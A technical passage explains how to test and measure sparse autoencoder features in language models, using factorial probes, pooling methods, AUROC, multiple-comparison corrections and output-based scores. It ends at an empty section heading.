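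Insertion shows only that the tokens are enough to activate a feature. Testing whether they are necessary requires removing them. For features that insertion did not explain, Google's Gemini 3 Pro paraphrased the reasoning texts that activated them most and wrote non-reasoning texts that contained the suspected pattern. A paraphrase counted as a counterexample if the activation fell below 5% of the original maximum, and a non-reasoning text counted if it exceeded 50%. None of the 248 features tested qualified as a genuine detector of reasoning. The test was severe, since Gemini was looking for failures and had up to ten rounds to find them. It shows that counterexamples exist for these features but not how common they are.

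*From Input to Output* (2026) describes an automated agent that can insert any token in the vocabulary into a very short text, such as "The" followed by the token. If a feature fires on "The sorry", it doesn't need an apology to fire. If it doesn't fire, the result is harder to interpret, because the feature may need both the word and a context that the template lacks.

### Eight texts for one feature

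Each of these probes changes one thing at a time. When properties tend to occur together, it is more informative to test every combination of them. The feature that fired on the apology calls for three properties, each present or absent:

- **W**: the word "sorry" occurs in the text.
- **C**: the writer apologises, by admitting a fault and expressing regret.
- **N**: "sorry" is a likely next token.

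Three properties with two levels each give $2^3 = 8$ combinations, or cells, which statisticians call a $2^3$ factorial design. The table gives one text for each cell. The cells without an apology use condolences, because condolences express regret without admitting fault.

Every text ends in "so", and the researcher reads the activation at that token. The activation can't be read at "sorry" because four of the texts don't contain it. N describes only what follows one position, so taking the peak over the whole text would mix positions with different next tokens. A feature that fires only on "sorry" would give zero in every cell when read at "so", but the original activation of 10 at "so" has already ruled that out.

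The last four columns contain the activations of four invented features. The word feature fires at 10 whenever W holds, the apology feature whenever C holds and the next-token feature whenever N holds. The combination feature fires only when the text has both the word and an apology.

| W | C | N | Text up to the reading | Word | Apology | Next-token | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
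| yes | yes | yes | I forgot your birthday and I have no excuse. I am sorry, so | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| yes | yes | no | I am sorry I forgot your birthday. I have no excuse, so | 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| yes | no | yes | I heard that your father died and I have no words. I am sorry, so | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| yes | no | no | I am sorry that your father died. I have no words, so | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| no | yes | yes | Forgive me. I forgot your birthday and I have no excuse. I am so | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
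| no | yes | no | Forgive me, I forgot your birthday. I have no excuse, so | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| no | no | yes | I heard that your father died and I have no words. I am so | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| no | no | no | I heard that your father died. I have no words, so | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All four features have an activation of 10 in the top row, so we can't distinguish them using the original message alone, but we can with the other seven rows.

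The entries under N are only expectations about how the model will behave. Before using the texts, a researcher should check the probability the model gives to "sorry" after each one, and rewrite any text whose probability, judged against a chosen cut-off, doesn't match its entry.

### Main effects and interactions

Eight readings are easy to scan when they are all 0 or 10. Real activations are messier, and two kinds of average help. Biswas's course notes, *Design and Analysis of Experiments II*, define the main effect of a property as the average reading where it is present minus the average where it is absent. For W this is

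$$E_W = \bar{z}_{W=1} - \bar{z}_{W=0}$$

where each average covers four cells. The word feature averages 10 in the cells with "sorry" and 0 in the others, so its main effect for W is 10. C and N each hold in half of the cells with "sorry" and half of those without, so their main effects are 0.

An interaction measures whether the effect of one property depends on another. Let $\bar{z}_{wc}$ be the average reading over both levels of N, with the subscripts showing whether W and C are present. The interaction of W and C is half the difference between the effect of the word in an apology and its effect elsewhere:

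$$E_{WC} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(\bar{z}_{11}-\bar{z}_{01})-(\bar{z}_{10}-\bar{z}_{00})\right]$$

For the combination feature, $\bar{z}_{11}$ is 10 and the other three averages are 0. The main effect of W is $(10+0)/2-(0+0)/2=5$, the main effect of C is also 5, and the interaction is $\tfrac{1}{2}[(10-0)-(0-0)]=5$. The results below also include an additive feature, whose activation increases by 5 with the word and by another 5 with the apology.

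| Invented feature | W | C | N | W×C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Apology | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Next-token | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Combination | 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Additive | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

The combination feature's activation isn't 5 in any cell. Its main effect of 5 for W is an average, because adding the word raises the activation by 10 in an apology but doesn't change it in a condolence. According to lecture notes from Purdue University, a main effect needs careful interpretation whenever its factor takes part in an interaction. Someone who looked only at the main effects, (5, 5, 0), might conclude that the feature responds moderately to the word and moderately to apologies. That describes the additive feature, which has the same main effects and the same activation of 10 on the original message, so only the interaction distinguishes the two.

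An accurate label for the combination feature would be "the word 'sorry' used to apologise". The feature does not fire on "I am sorry that your father died", as a dictionary feature for the word would, or on "Forgive me", as an ordinary concept detector for apologies would.

The interaction may also come from the SAE's activation function. Suppose the encoder adds 5 for the word and 5 for an apology, and the feature has a JumpReLU threshold of 6. Either property alone gives a raw value of 5, which the threshold sets to zero, but both together give 10, which passes unchanged. The feature therefore activates only when both are present, even though the model's vector carries them as separate contributions. A researcher can check for this by recording the raw value before the threshold. Cammarata and colleagues did something similar for their curve neurons, because values below zero showed how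 close an inactive neuron was to firing.

With several texts in each cell, it is possible to estimate how uncertain the effects are. If there are $n$ texts per cell and the readings within a cell have a standard deviation of $S$, the standard error of any main effect or interaction is

$$\text{SE} = \frac{2S}{\sqrt{8n}}$$

With five texts per cell and a standard deviation of 4, the standard error of each effect is about 1.3, so an effect of 5 would stand out clearly but an effect of 2 would not. Each effect is estimated from all 40 texts, so the design needs fewer texts than a separate experiment for each property. The formula assumes that the readings in every cell are roughly normally distributed, with a similar spread. SAE activations often break this assumption because many are exactly zero, so the standard error is only a rough guide.

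### The code-error feature

Templeton and colleagues followed the same logic, though without a full factorial design, when they studied one feature in Claude 3 Sonnet. They began with a short Python function that adds two numbers, with the variable "right" misspelled as "rihgt". The feature fired almost continuously from the misspelling onward. This result fits several labels, including misspellings, faulty Python and programming errors in general.

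They changed the programming language first. The feature also fired on similar bugs in C and Scheme, so it was not specific to Python. Then they put the same misspelling in an English request for directions that included "turn rihgt". The feature did not fire, which suggests that it does not detect typos in general. The result also suggests that the feature was not responding to the unusual tokens that "rihgt" probably produces, since those tokens would be much the same in both settings.

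The feature could still have been detecting only typos in code, so Templeton and colleagues tested it on errors without a misspelling. It fired on a division by zero and on a call to repeat a message −1 times. In natural examples, it also fired on array overflows, writes to a null pointer and false assertions such as 1==2. The team concluded that the feature represents a broad variety of errors in code, but did not claim that it covers all of them.

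The hand-written tests show whether the feature responds to errors in code or only to words about crashing. The top examples leave this open because several of the strongest natural ones contain names such as "thisFunctionCrashes" and "hahahaICrash" in code that also fails. A feature for words about crashing would fit these examples well, but it would not fire on a division of 1 by 0, where no such word appears.

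Some combinations are still worth testing. If the function spelled the variable "rihgt" everywhere, including where it first names it, the code would contain a typo but still run. This would directly test whether the feature responds to typos in code or to errors in code. A wrong sum in an English sentence would show whether the feature needs code at all, since typos are only one kind of error in prose.

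Another feature in the same study was tested on more closely matched inputs. It fires on the function name "bar" when the function adds two numbers but not when it multiplies them, although the two definitions differ by only one symbol. It also fires on "bar" when the function calls another function that adds, but not when it calls one that multiplies. The feature therefore can't be responding to the name alone. Nor can it be responding only to a nearby plus sign, because in the tests with calls, the program where it didn't fire also contained an addition function.

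A participant in the discussion *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* asks whether "code error" fits the first feature only at its largest activations. If the feature does other things at lower activations, ablating it should damage abilities unrelated to errors. The hand-written tests can't rule this out because they were designed to find the boundaries of the proposed label. Finding an unrelated second use requires a broad sample of weaker activations.

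Templeton and colleagues took the tests as evidence that the feature activates in response to bugs, but not that it affects the model's behaviour. To test that effect, they steered the model by raising the feature's activation on correct code, and the model predicted an error message.

### Where the design is weak

Some cells are hard to fill with natural text. People rarely write "I am sorry, so" and stop, and "I have no words, so" is slightly odd. An unusual sentence may activate or suppress features for reasons unrelated to the three properties. The texts in a cell may also be a biased sample of what people write, which is the problem Templeton and colleagues had in assessing sensitivity. But leaving a cell empty limits what the researcher can estimate. Eight cells are just enough to estimate the overall average, three main effects, three two-way interactions and one three-way interaction.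 With seven, the researcher has to assume that one of these is zero, usually the three-way interaction.

The texts also differ in the meaning of "so", which the table doesn't show. It means "very" where N holds and "therefore" where it doesn't. A feature that fires on "so" as an intensifier would look exactly like the next-token feature. Another probe, "You remembered my birthday! I am so", can separate them because it uses the intensifier but makes "happy" or "grateful" more likely than "sorry".

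Position creates a similar problem. In the texts with both W and N, "sorry" comes two tokens before the reading, but in those with W alone it comes much earlier. If a word's influence weakens with distance, a feature that responds only to the word could appear to respond to N as well. The texts also vary in length, and some SAE features track a token's position. Adding neutral words can even out the lengths, and moving "sorry" around within each cell can show whether distance matters.

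Tokenisation adds differences that a reader can't see. "Sorry" at the start of a sentence and "sorry" in the middle are usually different tokens, and a paraphrase or translation may turn one token into several. Minegishi and colleagues avoided part of this problem by using only single-token words, but this excludes many rare words and names. When the property of interest can't vary without changing the tokens, it is best to use several versions of the input that change the tokens in different ways.

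Condolences are a demanding control, but they mean that all the texts express regret. A feature for any expression of regret would fire at about 10 in all eight cells, so every effect would be zero, and only the high average would show that the feature responds to something the texts share. Adding "The house was in a sorry state, so" and "The house was in a bad state, so" would show whether the feature also fires without regret.

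N has a different limitation, which better texts can't remove. It measures whether a feature fires when "sorry" is likely to come next, not whether the feature makes "sorry" likely. Earlier layers may already have made the word likely, and the feature may only respond to that. The word feature could also promote "sorry" in all four texts that contain the word, even those where another token is more likely to come next, and its main effect for N would still be zero.

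## Combining activations across many inputs into one measure

The eight-text design compares activations at one chosen token. Most studies compare hundreds of texts of different lengths, where a token in one text has no counterpart in the others, so the researcher has to reduce each text to one number and then summarise those numbers across texts. Both steps discard information, and how the researcher does each one can change which feature looks like the best match for a concept.

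### From tokens to one number per text

Let $z_t$ be a feature's activation at token $t$ of a text with $T$ tokens. Three common ways of pooling the tokens are

$$y_{\text{last}} = z_T, \qquad y_{\max} = \max_t z_t, \qquad y_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} z_t$$

Suppose an apology is 20 tokens long and we compare two invented features on it. The spike feature reaches 40 on one token in the middle and is zero everywhere else. The steady feature is 3 on all 20 tokens. The spike feature has the higher maximum (40 against 3), but the steady feature has the higher mean (3 against 2) and the higher activation on the last token (3 against 0).

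*Follow the Features* (2026), which uses SAE features to select training examples for a language model, argues for using the last token because only its vector can draw on the whole text. In its comparison, the last token beat the mean by 4.18% to 3.68% on a combined benchmark score, which is too small a difference to be strong evidence. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, cite evidence that the vector at a full stop carries a summary of the sentence before it. That may suit a concept detector, but a dictionary feature usually activates at the word it responds to and may be inactive by the last token.

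The maximum detects a feature even if it fires on only one token. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* uses it partly to reduce the influence of text length and repeated words. Length still matters, because extra tokens can raise a maximum but never lower it. The paper also splits its texts into 64-token pieces, which largely removes this problem.

Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, instead sum each feature's activations over the text and record a 1 if the total exceeds 1, and a 0 otherwise. Classifiers trained on these values detected toxic text and harmful prompts better than a linear probe on the last token's vector. But the sum grows with the length of the text, so a feature with an activation of 0.1 on each of 11 tokens would count as active, while one that activated only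 once, at 0.9, would not.

No single pooling method works best for every task. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) pooled the model's own activation vectors to measure environmental, social and governance content. The last token worked best for the environmental task, and the maximum worked best for the other two. For a single feature, the choice should depend on the hypothesis. The maximum suits the claim that the feature fires somewhere in an apology, and the mean suits the claim that it stays active throughout.

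Padding can distort any of these measures. Software usually processes texts in batches and pads the shorter ones with extra tokens to the same length. The model computes vectors at those positions too, so the researcher has to exclude them. If the apology is followed by 20 padding tokens on which the steady feature is inactive, the feature's mean falls from 3 to 1.5 and its last-token value falls to 0. If a feature fires on padding, its maximum may come from a padding token instead of the text. In many models the first token also has an unusually large activation vector, so it is safer to exclude that token as well.

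### Firing rates, sensitivity and specificity

Let $y_j$ now be the pooled activation in text $j$. Suppose the researcher has $n_A$ texts that fit a label, such as apologies, and $n_B$ that don't. The firing rate in a class is the share of its texts in which the activation exceeds a threshold $\theta$:

$$r_A = \frac{1}{n_A}\sum_{j \in A} \mathbf{1}[y_j > \theta]$$

The firing rate on apologies, $r_A$, is the feature's sensitivity. Specificity has two formulas:

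$$\text{silent share} = 1 - r_B, \qquad \text{fitting share} = \frac{n_A r_A}{n_A r_A + n_B r_B}$$

The silent share is the proportion of texts not fitting the label on which the feature doesn't fire. The fitting share is the proportion of the feature's firings that fit the label, which Templeton and colleagues estimated for the Golden Gate Bridge feature. Suppose a feature labeled "apologies" fires on all five apologies in a test set and on two of the five other texts. Its silent share is 60% and its fitting share is 5/7, or 71%. With 500 other texts and the same firing rates, the silent share would still be 60%, but the fitting share would drop to about 2%.

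All these figures depend on the threshold $\theta$. Zero is the simplest choice, but it counts weak activations the same as strong ones. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* sets the threshold at half the feature's standard deviation on ordinary text or at 0.01, whichever is higher.

In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), Jiang, Sun and colleagues used firing rates to compare datasets. For each of an SAE's 65,536 features, they subtracted the firing rate in one dataset from the rate in another, then looked at the largest differences. They tested this on film descriptions of known genres and on answers written in known tones. A language model scored how well the top five labels matched the known difference, giving 1 for the same property and 0.5 for a related one. Scores averaged 0.75 for genres and 0.8 for tones. For an imaginative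 tone, though, the top feature had a label about groups gathering to share stories. Such a feature may distinguish the datasets well without representing the tone itself.

### Measures that use the size of the activation

The difference of class means is $D = \bar{y}_A - \bar{y}_B$. Cohen's $d$, which the reasoning study also used to measure the effect of inserted tokens, is $D/s_{\text{pooled}}$, where the denominator pools the standard deviations $s_A$ and $s_B$ of the two classes:

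$$s_{\text{pooled}} = \sqrt{\frac{(n_A-1)s_A^2 + (n_B-1)s_B^2}{n_A+n_B-2}}$$

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, uses only the order of the activations. It is the probability that a random text from class A has a higher activation than a random text from class B, with ties counted as half:

$$\text{AUROC} = P(y_A > y_B) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(y_A = y_B)$$

A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. Since AUROC covers every possible threshold, the researcher doesn't have to choose one.

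The table gives the maximum activation of each of the two invented features in each of ten texts, followed by the measures computed from these maximums. A feature counts as firing when its activation is above zero. The last row is a distance between distributions, explained below.

| | Spike feature | Steady feature | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five apologies | 40, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 3, 4, 5, 4, 4 | |
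| Five other texts | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 0, 0, 4 | |
| Mean over apologies | 8 | 4 | Spike |
| Difference of class means | 8 | 3 | Spike |
| Firing rates | 20% and 0% | 100% and 40% | |
| Difference of firing rates | 20 points | 60 points | Steady |
| Ratio of firing rates | 21 | 2.5 | Spike |
| Cohen's $d$ | 0.63 | 2.27 | Steady |
| AUROC | 0.60 | 0.90 | Steady |
| Jensen–Shannon distance | 0.33 | 0.78 | Steady |

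The spike feature leads in the means only because of one text. Its ratio of firing rates is high because it never fires outside apologies. The ratio would be infinite without the 0.01 added to both rates, a correction taken from *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* If the label is "apologies", the steady feature is the better match. The spike feature may still have a narrower meaning that only the first apology contains, which an average over all five can't show.

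Ties matter more for SAE features than for most data because so many activations are exactly zero. The AUROC formula in the reasoning study gives no credit for ties. The spike feature would score 0.20 under that formula, which looks worse than chance even though the feature never fires on the wrong texts.

Features also differ in scale. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues, 2026) plots two features from one SAE on the same collection of news articles. The first has activations between roughly 400 and 560, and the second between 15 and 45. A difference of 10 between class means would be minor for the first and large for the second. Cohen's $d$ and AUROC both remove this difference. Dividing by the feature's peak activation over a large dataset does too, but then a single extreme token sets the scale.

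### Concept separability

Two classes can have the same firing rate, or even the same mean, and still produce different patterns of activation. A feature might fire on every sports article and every business article, but at clearly different strengths. Fereidouni and colleagues therefore compare the full distributions. If $f_i$ is the distribution of a feature's activations in class $i$, and $M$ is the average of the $k$ class distributions, their distance is

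$$D_{\text{JS}} = \sqrt{\frac{H(M) - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} H(f_i)}{\log_2 k}}$$

Here $H$ is the entropy, which measures how spread out a distribution is. The distance is 0 if all classes have the same distribution, because mixing them adds no spread, and 1 if the distributions don't overlap at all. The values in the table come from sorting the activations into three bins: zero, above zero up to 2, and above 2.

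The concept separability score is the average of this distance over every neuron or feature in a layer. On news articles in four topics, the neurons of Gemma 2 2B scored 0.366, an SAE with about 16,000 features scored 0.650, and one with about 65,000 scored 0.709. The gain was smaller for texts labelled by emotion, where the scores were 0.322, 0.431 and 0.446.

Fereidouni and colleagues assign a distance of 1 to any unit whose activations all come from a single class. If only nonzero activations count, the spike feature scores 1 instead of 0.33. A rarely active feature can get this score by firing on a few texts from one class, while an ordinary neuron is active on nearly all texts, so the rule may account for part of the SAEs' lead. The score does seem to measure something useful, because higher scores correlated with more selective removal of a concept from the model ($r = 0.77$). But we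 can't tell from it whether a feature that separates sports from business responds to the topic or to words such as "match" and "shares".

### Averaging before or after encoding

Averages are also sensitive to the order of operations. Suppose a feature's raw value, before the activation function, is +3 in one text and −3 in another. ReLU turns these into 3 and 0, and their mean is 1.5. If the researcher averages the raw values first, the result is 0, and ReLU leaves it at 0. More generally, for raw values $a_j$,

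$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_j \text{ReLU}(a_j) \;\ge\; \text{ReLU}\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_j a_j\Big)$$

The same thing happens if the researcher averages the model's activation vectors and passes the result through the SAE, because the encoder is linear up to its activation function. Averaging first lets negative values cancel positive ones.

With JumpReLU, either encoding first or averaging first can give the larger result. If the threshold is 5, raw values of 8 and 0 give a mean of 4 when encoded first, but 0 when averaged first, because their average of 4 is below the threshold. Raw values of 8 and 4 also give 4 when encoded first, because the threshold removes the 4, but they give 6 when averaged first, because their average is above the threshold.

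A researcher who wants to interpret an existing feature should normally encode before averaging, because the feature's label describes when it fires on individual tokens, and an average vector may be unlike anything in the SAE's training data. Der and colleagues measured the effect on reconstruction by dividing the squared error by the squared length of the original vectors, so an SAE that always output zeros would score 1. Their ordinary SAE scored 0.162 on single tokens but 0.355 on averages.

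### Turn-averaged SAEs

Der and colleagues get around the mismatch by training an SAE on averages from the start. For a turn $\mathcal{T}$, which is one message from the user or the assistant, they average the residual stream over all its tokens and train the SAE to reconstruct the result:

$$\bar{x} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{T}|}\sum_{t \in \mathcal{T}} x_t$$

Their main SAE was trained on layer 19 activations of the open model Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, taken from assistant messages. It has 32,768 features, of which about 128 are active on each turn. An ordinary SAE of the same size produces about 128 activations at every token, or 38,400 for a 300-token message. Averaging over tokens should also remove much of the detail that changes from one token to the next and keep what persists, such as topic or style.

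Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (June 2026) introduced the method with a number puzzle. A user asks for the highest number below 100 that doesn't contain the digit 9, and the assistant answers 95. The ordinary SAE's strongest features concern digits and arithmetic. The turn-averaged SAE has an active feature labelled as incorrect answers to digit-exclusion puzzles.

The researchers chose this example by hand for contrast, and the feature's label came from its top-activating examples. Two of the top examples they show are wrong answers to similar puzzles, so the feature may respond to this kind of puzzle even when the answer is right. Changing the answer in the example from 95 to the correct 88 would test this.

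They also ran two larger comparisons with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge. To measure discrimination, they showed the judge a turn's feature labels and had it pick the turn from ten candidates. It picked correctly 74% of the time with turn-averaged features, 87% with ordinary features pooled by their sum, and 95% with ordinary features pooled by their maximum. Switching from sum to maximum pooling therefore raised accuracy by eight points on its own.

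To measure coverage, the judge chose which of two feature lists described a turn more completely. Anthropic reports that it chose turn-averaged features 77% of the time, and the full paper gives 79.7% against ordinary features pooled by their maximum. When the researchers supplied the beginning of Sonnet's answer, Sonnet chose them only 51% of the time, no better than chance. A smaller Claude model still chose turn-averaged features more often, with or without a supplied beginning, and they also scored higher on a measure based on text similarity.

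The two results are compatible because a rare word can identify a message without describing it, while a general description may fit many messages. A turn-averaged SAE also can't be used to interpret features in an ordinary SAE, such as the apology feature, because it learns new ones.

### Averaging over translations

Researchers can also average activations across languages to separate a meaning from the words that express it. O'Reilly, Jiménez-Ruiz and Weyde (2025), in *Disentangling concept semantics via multilingual averaging in Sparse Autoencoders*, began with short English descriptions of categories such as "author" from databases about conferences. They machine-translated each description into French and Chinese and recorded which SAE features fired in Gemma 2 2B. They then paired English with one translation at a time, deleted every feature that fired in only one of the two languages,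 and averaged the rest.

In one case, 11 features fired on the English description of an author, and three remained after the comparison with Chinese. One of the three had activations of 57.1 in English and 21.1 in Chinese, which average to 39.1.

The researchers then tested whether categories with similar surviving features were ones that experts had matched across databases. For the shorter descriptions, the correlation with the experts' matches rose from 0.09 in English alone to 0.39 with French and 0.33 with Chinese. For the longer descriptions, it rose from 0.18 to 0.20 with French and 0.35 with Chinese. This suggests that the deleted features included a lot of noise, but it doesn't show that the rest are concept detectors. The labels of the three surviving features mention the tokens "Sant" and "N" and numerical outputs, but not authors. French also shares words with English, including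 "contribution", which appears in the descriptions, so a feature that responds to a word rather than a concept could survive that comparison.

The deletion step removes language-specific features by requiring a feature to activate in every language. A plain average would keep them at a reduced value. Across ten languages, a feature that reaches 50 in English and stays at 0 in the other nine has a mean of 5, the same as a feature that reaches 5 in every language.

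That requirement can also remove a good concept detector. If a feature has an independent 90% chance of firing in each language, it fires in all ten only 35% of the time. A plain average keeps most of the feature's strength even when a poor translation or the SAE's threshold produces one zero. Reporting the firing rate across languages alongside the mean distinguishes this feature from the English one, although how often features miss particular languages needs separate evidence.

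### Chance winners in a large search

All these measures become less trustworthy when a researcher computes them for every feature and reports the best one. If $m$ features have no relation to a concept and the researcher tests each at significance level $\alpha$, the expected number of false positives is $m\alpha$. *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) gives the example of 60 tests at 0.05, which produce three. An SAE with 16,384 features would produce

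$$16{,}384 \times 0.05 \approx 819$$

The top-ranked features can also have large effect sizes by chance. With 20 apologies and 20 other texts, the standard error of Cohen's $d$ is about $\sqrt{2/20} = 0.32$ when there is no real difference. If the features are independent and their activations roughly normal, the largest of 16,384 chance values will typically be about four standard errors above zero, which is a $d$ of about 1.3. The conventional cut-off for a large effect is 0.8. With 1,000 texts in each class, the same calculation gives only 0.18. The reasoning study sampled 1,000 texts from each corpus, and the average $d$ of its top 100 features was between 0.68 and 1.04 in its main experiments, so chance is not a plausible explanation for those differences.

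The Bonferroni correction divides $\alpha$ by the number of tests. For 16,384 features, a result would need a p-value below $0.05/16{,}384$, or about $3 \times 10^{-6}$. This makes even one false positive unlikely, but it requires a lot of data. With ten texts per class, there are 184,756 ways to divide the 20 texts into two groups of ten. A test based on those divisions can't give a p-value below $5.4 \times 10^{-6}$, so even a feature that separated the classes perfectly would not reach significance.

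The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It limits the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false positives among the features selected. *GEMCo* (2026), a study of counselling conversations, sets out the rule. The researcher sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest rank $k$ for which

$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{m}\,q$$

and selects the features with the $k$ smallest p-values. At $q = 0.10$, about ten of every 100 selected features may be false positives. That is often acceptable when the selected features are candidates for further testing.

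*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) limits the false discovery rate using artificial copies of features, called knockoffs. The copies imitate the correlations among the real features but have no connection of their own to the label. A feature passes if it predicts the label sufficiently better than its copy. Enkhbayar kept the 512 features with the highest average activation, out of 32,768 in an SAE for Pythia-70M, and tested them on 4,096 film-review sentences. With sentiment as the label and a target false discovery rate of 10%, 129 features passed.

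A feature can fail because the test lacks power or because a similar feature already carries the same information, so Enkhbayar goes too far in treating the other 75% as noise or spurious correlation. The guarantee also relies on a normal approximation, which fits SAE activations poorly.

A simpler approach is to choose features on one half of the texts and test them on the other. If ten features reach the second half, the correction for multiple testing only has to cover ten tests. The main danger is correlation between the halves. In the variable-selection simulations in *Automatic Statistical Test for Rationally Expressible Algorithms by Selective Inference* (2026), splitting kept false positives at the intended rate when the data were independent, but not when the two halves were correlated. Paraphrases and translations of one apology should therefore go into the same half. Testing one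 feature repeatedly as new texts arrive requires a different correction.

These corrections do not address real differences that have an uninteresting cause. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a brain-imaging study in which an uncorrected analysis found that a dead fish apparently responded to photographs. The paper's demonstration uses 300 film-review sentences and a BERT model with random weights. Some of the model's averaged activations correlated with sentiment at p < 0.05, and the usual corrections should remove those correlations. But a linear probe trained on the random model also predicted sentiment with some success. The paper therefore recommends running the same analysis on a randomised network and checking whether the trained model gives a clearly stronger result.

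Even a feature that passes a strict correction for multiple comparisons may be responding to a word that is common in one class. For one layer of Gemma 3 4B, the reasoning study repeated its token-insertion test on the 100 features with the highest AUROC among those that passed a Bonferroni-corrected test at 0.01, and 95 showed at least a small increase in activation.

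## The case for reading a feature by its effect on the output

Pooled activations, firing rates and AUROC summarise when a feature fires, but they don't show what it does once it is active. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan et al., 2025) argues that a description should cover both which inputs activate a feature and how the feature then changes the output, because the concept it represents depends on this causal role in the model.

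One of their examples is a feature that activates mainly on sentences about competition in business and finance. Amplifying it promotes the concept of war in the output. A label based on only the activating texts or only the output would miss one of these concepts. Together, the texts and the output suggest that the feature promotes "war" in business and social settings, as in "trade war" or "bidding war".

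Liu and Deng reach a similar view by considering SAE training. An SAE learns to reconstruct activations that the rest of the model uses, so its features inherit the functions of those activations.

Looking at outputs also has practical value because people often use labels to choose features for steering, and a feature may steer badly even if its label accurately describes its inputs. Parkhamchuk and Payne report that automated labels from Delphi, EleutherAI's labelling software, failed 38% of the time. Misidentified output features were one cause, along with poor sensitivity, factual errors and poor readability.

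### "Say X" features

Some of the clearest examples of output-promoting features come from Anthropic. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) studies Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small production model, using a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features. This relative of the SAE learns to reproduce the output of the model's MLPs, the parts of each layer that process each position separately.

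Given the text "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Haiku continues with "Austin". The researchers traced which features contributed to this answer. Features for "Dallas" activate features for Texas, and features for "capital" activate features the researchers labelled "say a capital". The Texas and "say a capital" features both activate features labelled "say Austin". The word "say" marks features that prepare the model to name a capital rather than represent one mentioned in the prompt.

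After settling on these labels, the team tested them by inhibiting each group, setting its features to a negative multiple of their original activations. Inhibiting the "Dallas" features weakened the Texas and "say Austin" features but left "say a capital" largely unchanged, and the model named other state capitals. When they inhibited "say a capital", the model gave completions that were not capitals. Inhibition tests whether a feature helps make a word likely, which the eight-text design could not do.

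Another feature is hard to label from its inputs. It fires when Haiku adds a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, as in 36 + 59. It also fires in tables of astronomical measurements, columns of costs and academic citations. In one citation, the volume number is 36 and the year before the journal's founding is 1959, so the volume appeared in 1995. These texts share almost no vocabulary, but each gives a reason to expect a number ending in 5.

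Replacing this feature with one for 9 + 9 changed the predicted year from 1995 to 1998. Yet suppressing the original feature had only a weak direct effect on the output. Most of its influence passed through later features, including some labelled "say a number ending in 5", so the logit lens would not show that influence.

These cases show that "say X" features exist, but not how common they are. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and they chose their published examples from the successes.

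### The input score and the output score

Arad and colleagues propose two scores for sorting features on a larger scale. Both use $L_i$, a feature's top 20 logit-lens tokens, which they treat as an accurate description of its role.

For the input score, they take between 20 and 100 texts that strongly activate the feature and record the token with the highest activation in each. If $T_i$ is the resulting list, the score is the share of its tokens that also appear in $L_i$:

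$$S_{\text{in}} = \frac{|\{t \in T_i : t \in L_i\}|}{|T_i|}$$

Suppose a feature peaks on "sorry" in 40 of 50 texts and on "so" in the other 10. If its logit-lens tokens include "sorry" but not "so", its input score is 0.8.

The output score measures what happens when the feature is amplified. The researchers give the model a neutral prompt, "In my experience,", and record its probabilities for the next token. They then run the prompt again, this time increasing the feature's activation by ten times the strongest activation of any feature. In each run, they find the token from $L_i$ that ranks highest among the predictions. If $p$ is its probability, $r$ its rank and $|V|$ the size of the vocabulary, then

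$$P = \left(1-\frac{r}{|V|}\right)p, \qquad S_{\text{out}} = P_{\text{steered}} - P_{\text{original}}$$

The rank makes little difference in practice. Gemma 2 has a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens, so the term in brackets is above 0.996 for any token in the top 1,000. None of the 20 tokens is likely to follow a neutral prompt, so the output score is close to the highest probability that any of them reaches under steering.

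Two features from Gemma 2 2B illustrate the difference. One, in layer 8, activates on "primary", and its top logit-lens tokens are forms of the same word. Its input score is 0.82 and its output score is 0.000005. The other, the "hair" feature in layer 22, has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Steering with the "hair" feature at a suitable strength made the model continue "She saw a" with a fluent sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess. Moderate steering with the "primary" feature had no visible effect on the topic.

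At high strength, though, the "primary" feature made the model repeat "school" over and over, as if the previous word had been "primary". This large effect does not count towards the output score because "school" is not among the feature's top logit-lens tokens. A low output score therefore means only that steering failed to promote the tokens in $L_i$. The feature may still promote other tokens through later layers.

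### What the input score leaves open

The input score compares two lists of tokens, so it can't distinguish dictionary features from concept detectors. A dictionary feature for "sorry" would score highly if its decoder also promoted "sorry". So would a concept detector that peaks on "sorry", "apologise" and "forgive" in different apologies and promotes all three words.

Two features from the model's first layer show how different high-scoring features can be. One has an input score of 0.89 and fires on the letters "in" at the end of words such as "elastin". The other has an input score of 0.82 and fires on "He" and "She", and its logit-lens tokens include "she", "It" and "we". A reader couldn't tell from the scores alone that one responds to a string of letters and the other to a class of pronouns.

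A feature can also depend entirely on one word and still have an input score of zero. This would happen if it fired only on "primary" and its decoder promoted only "school".

### One prompt and a very large push

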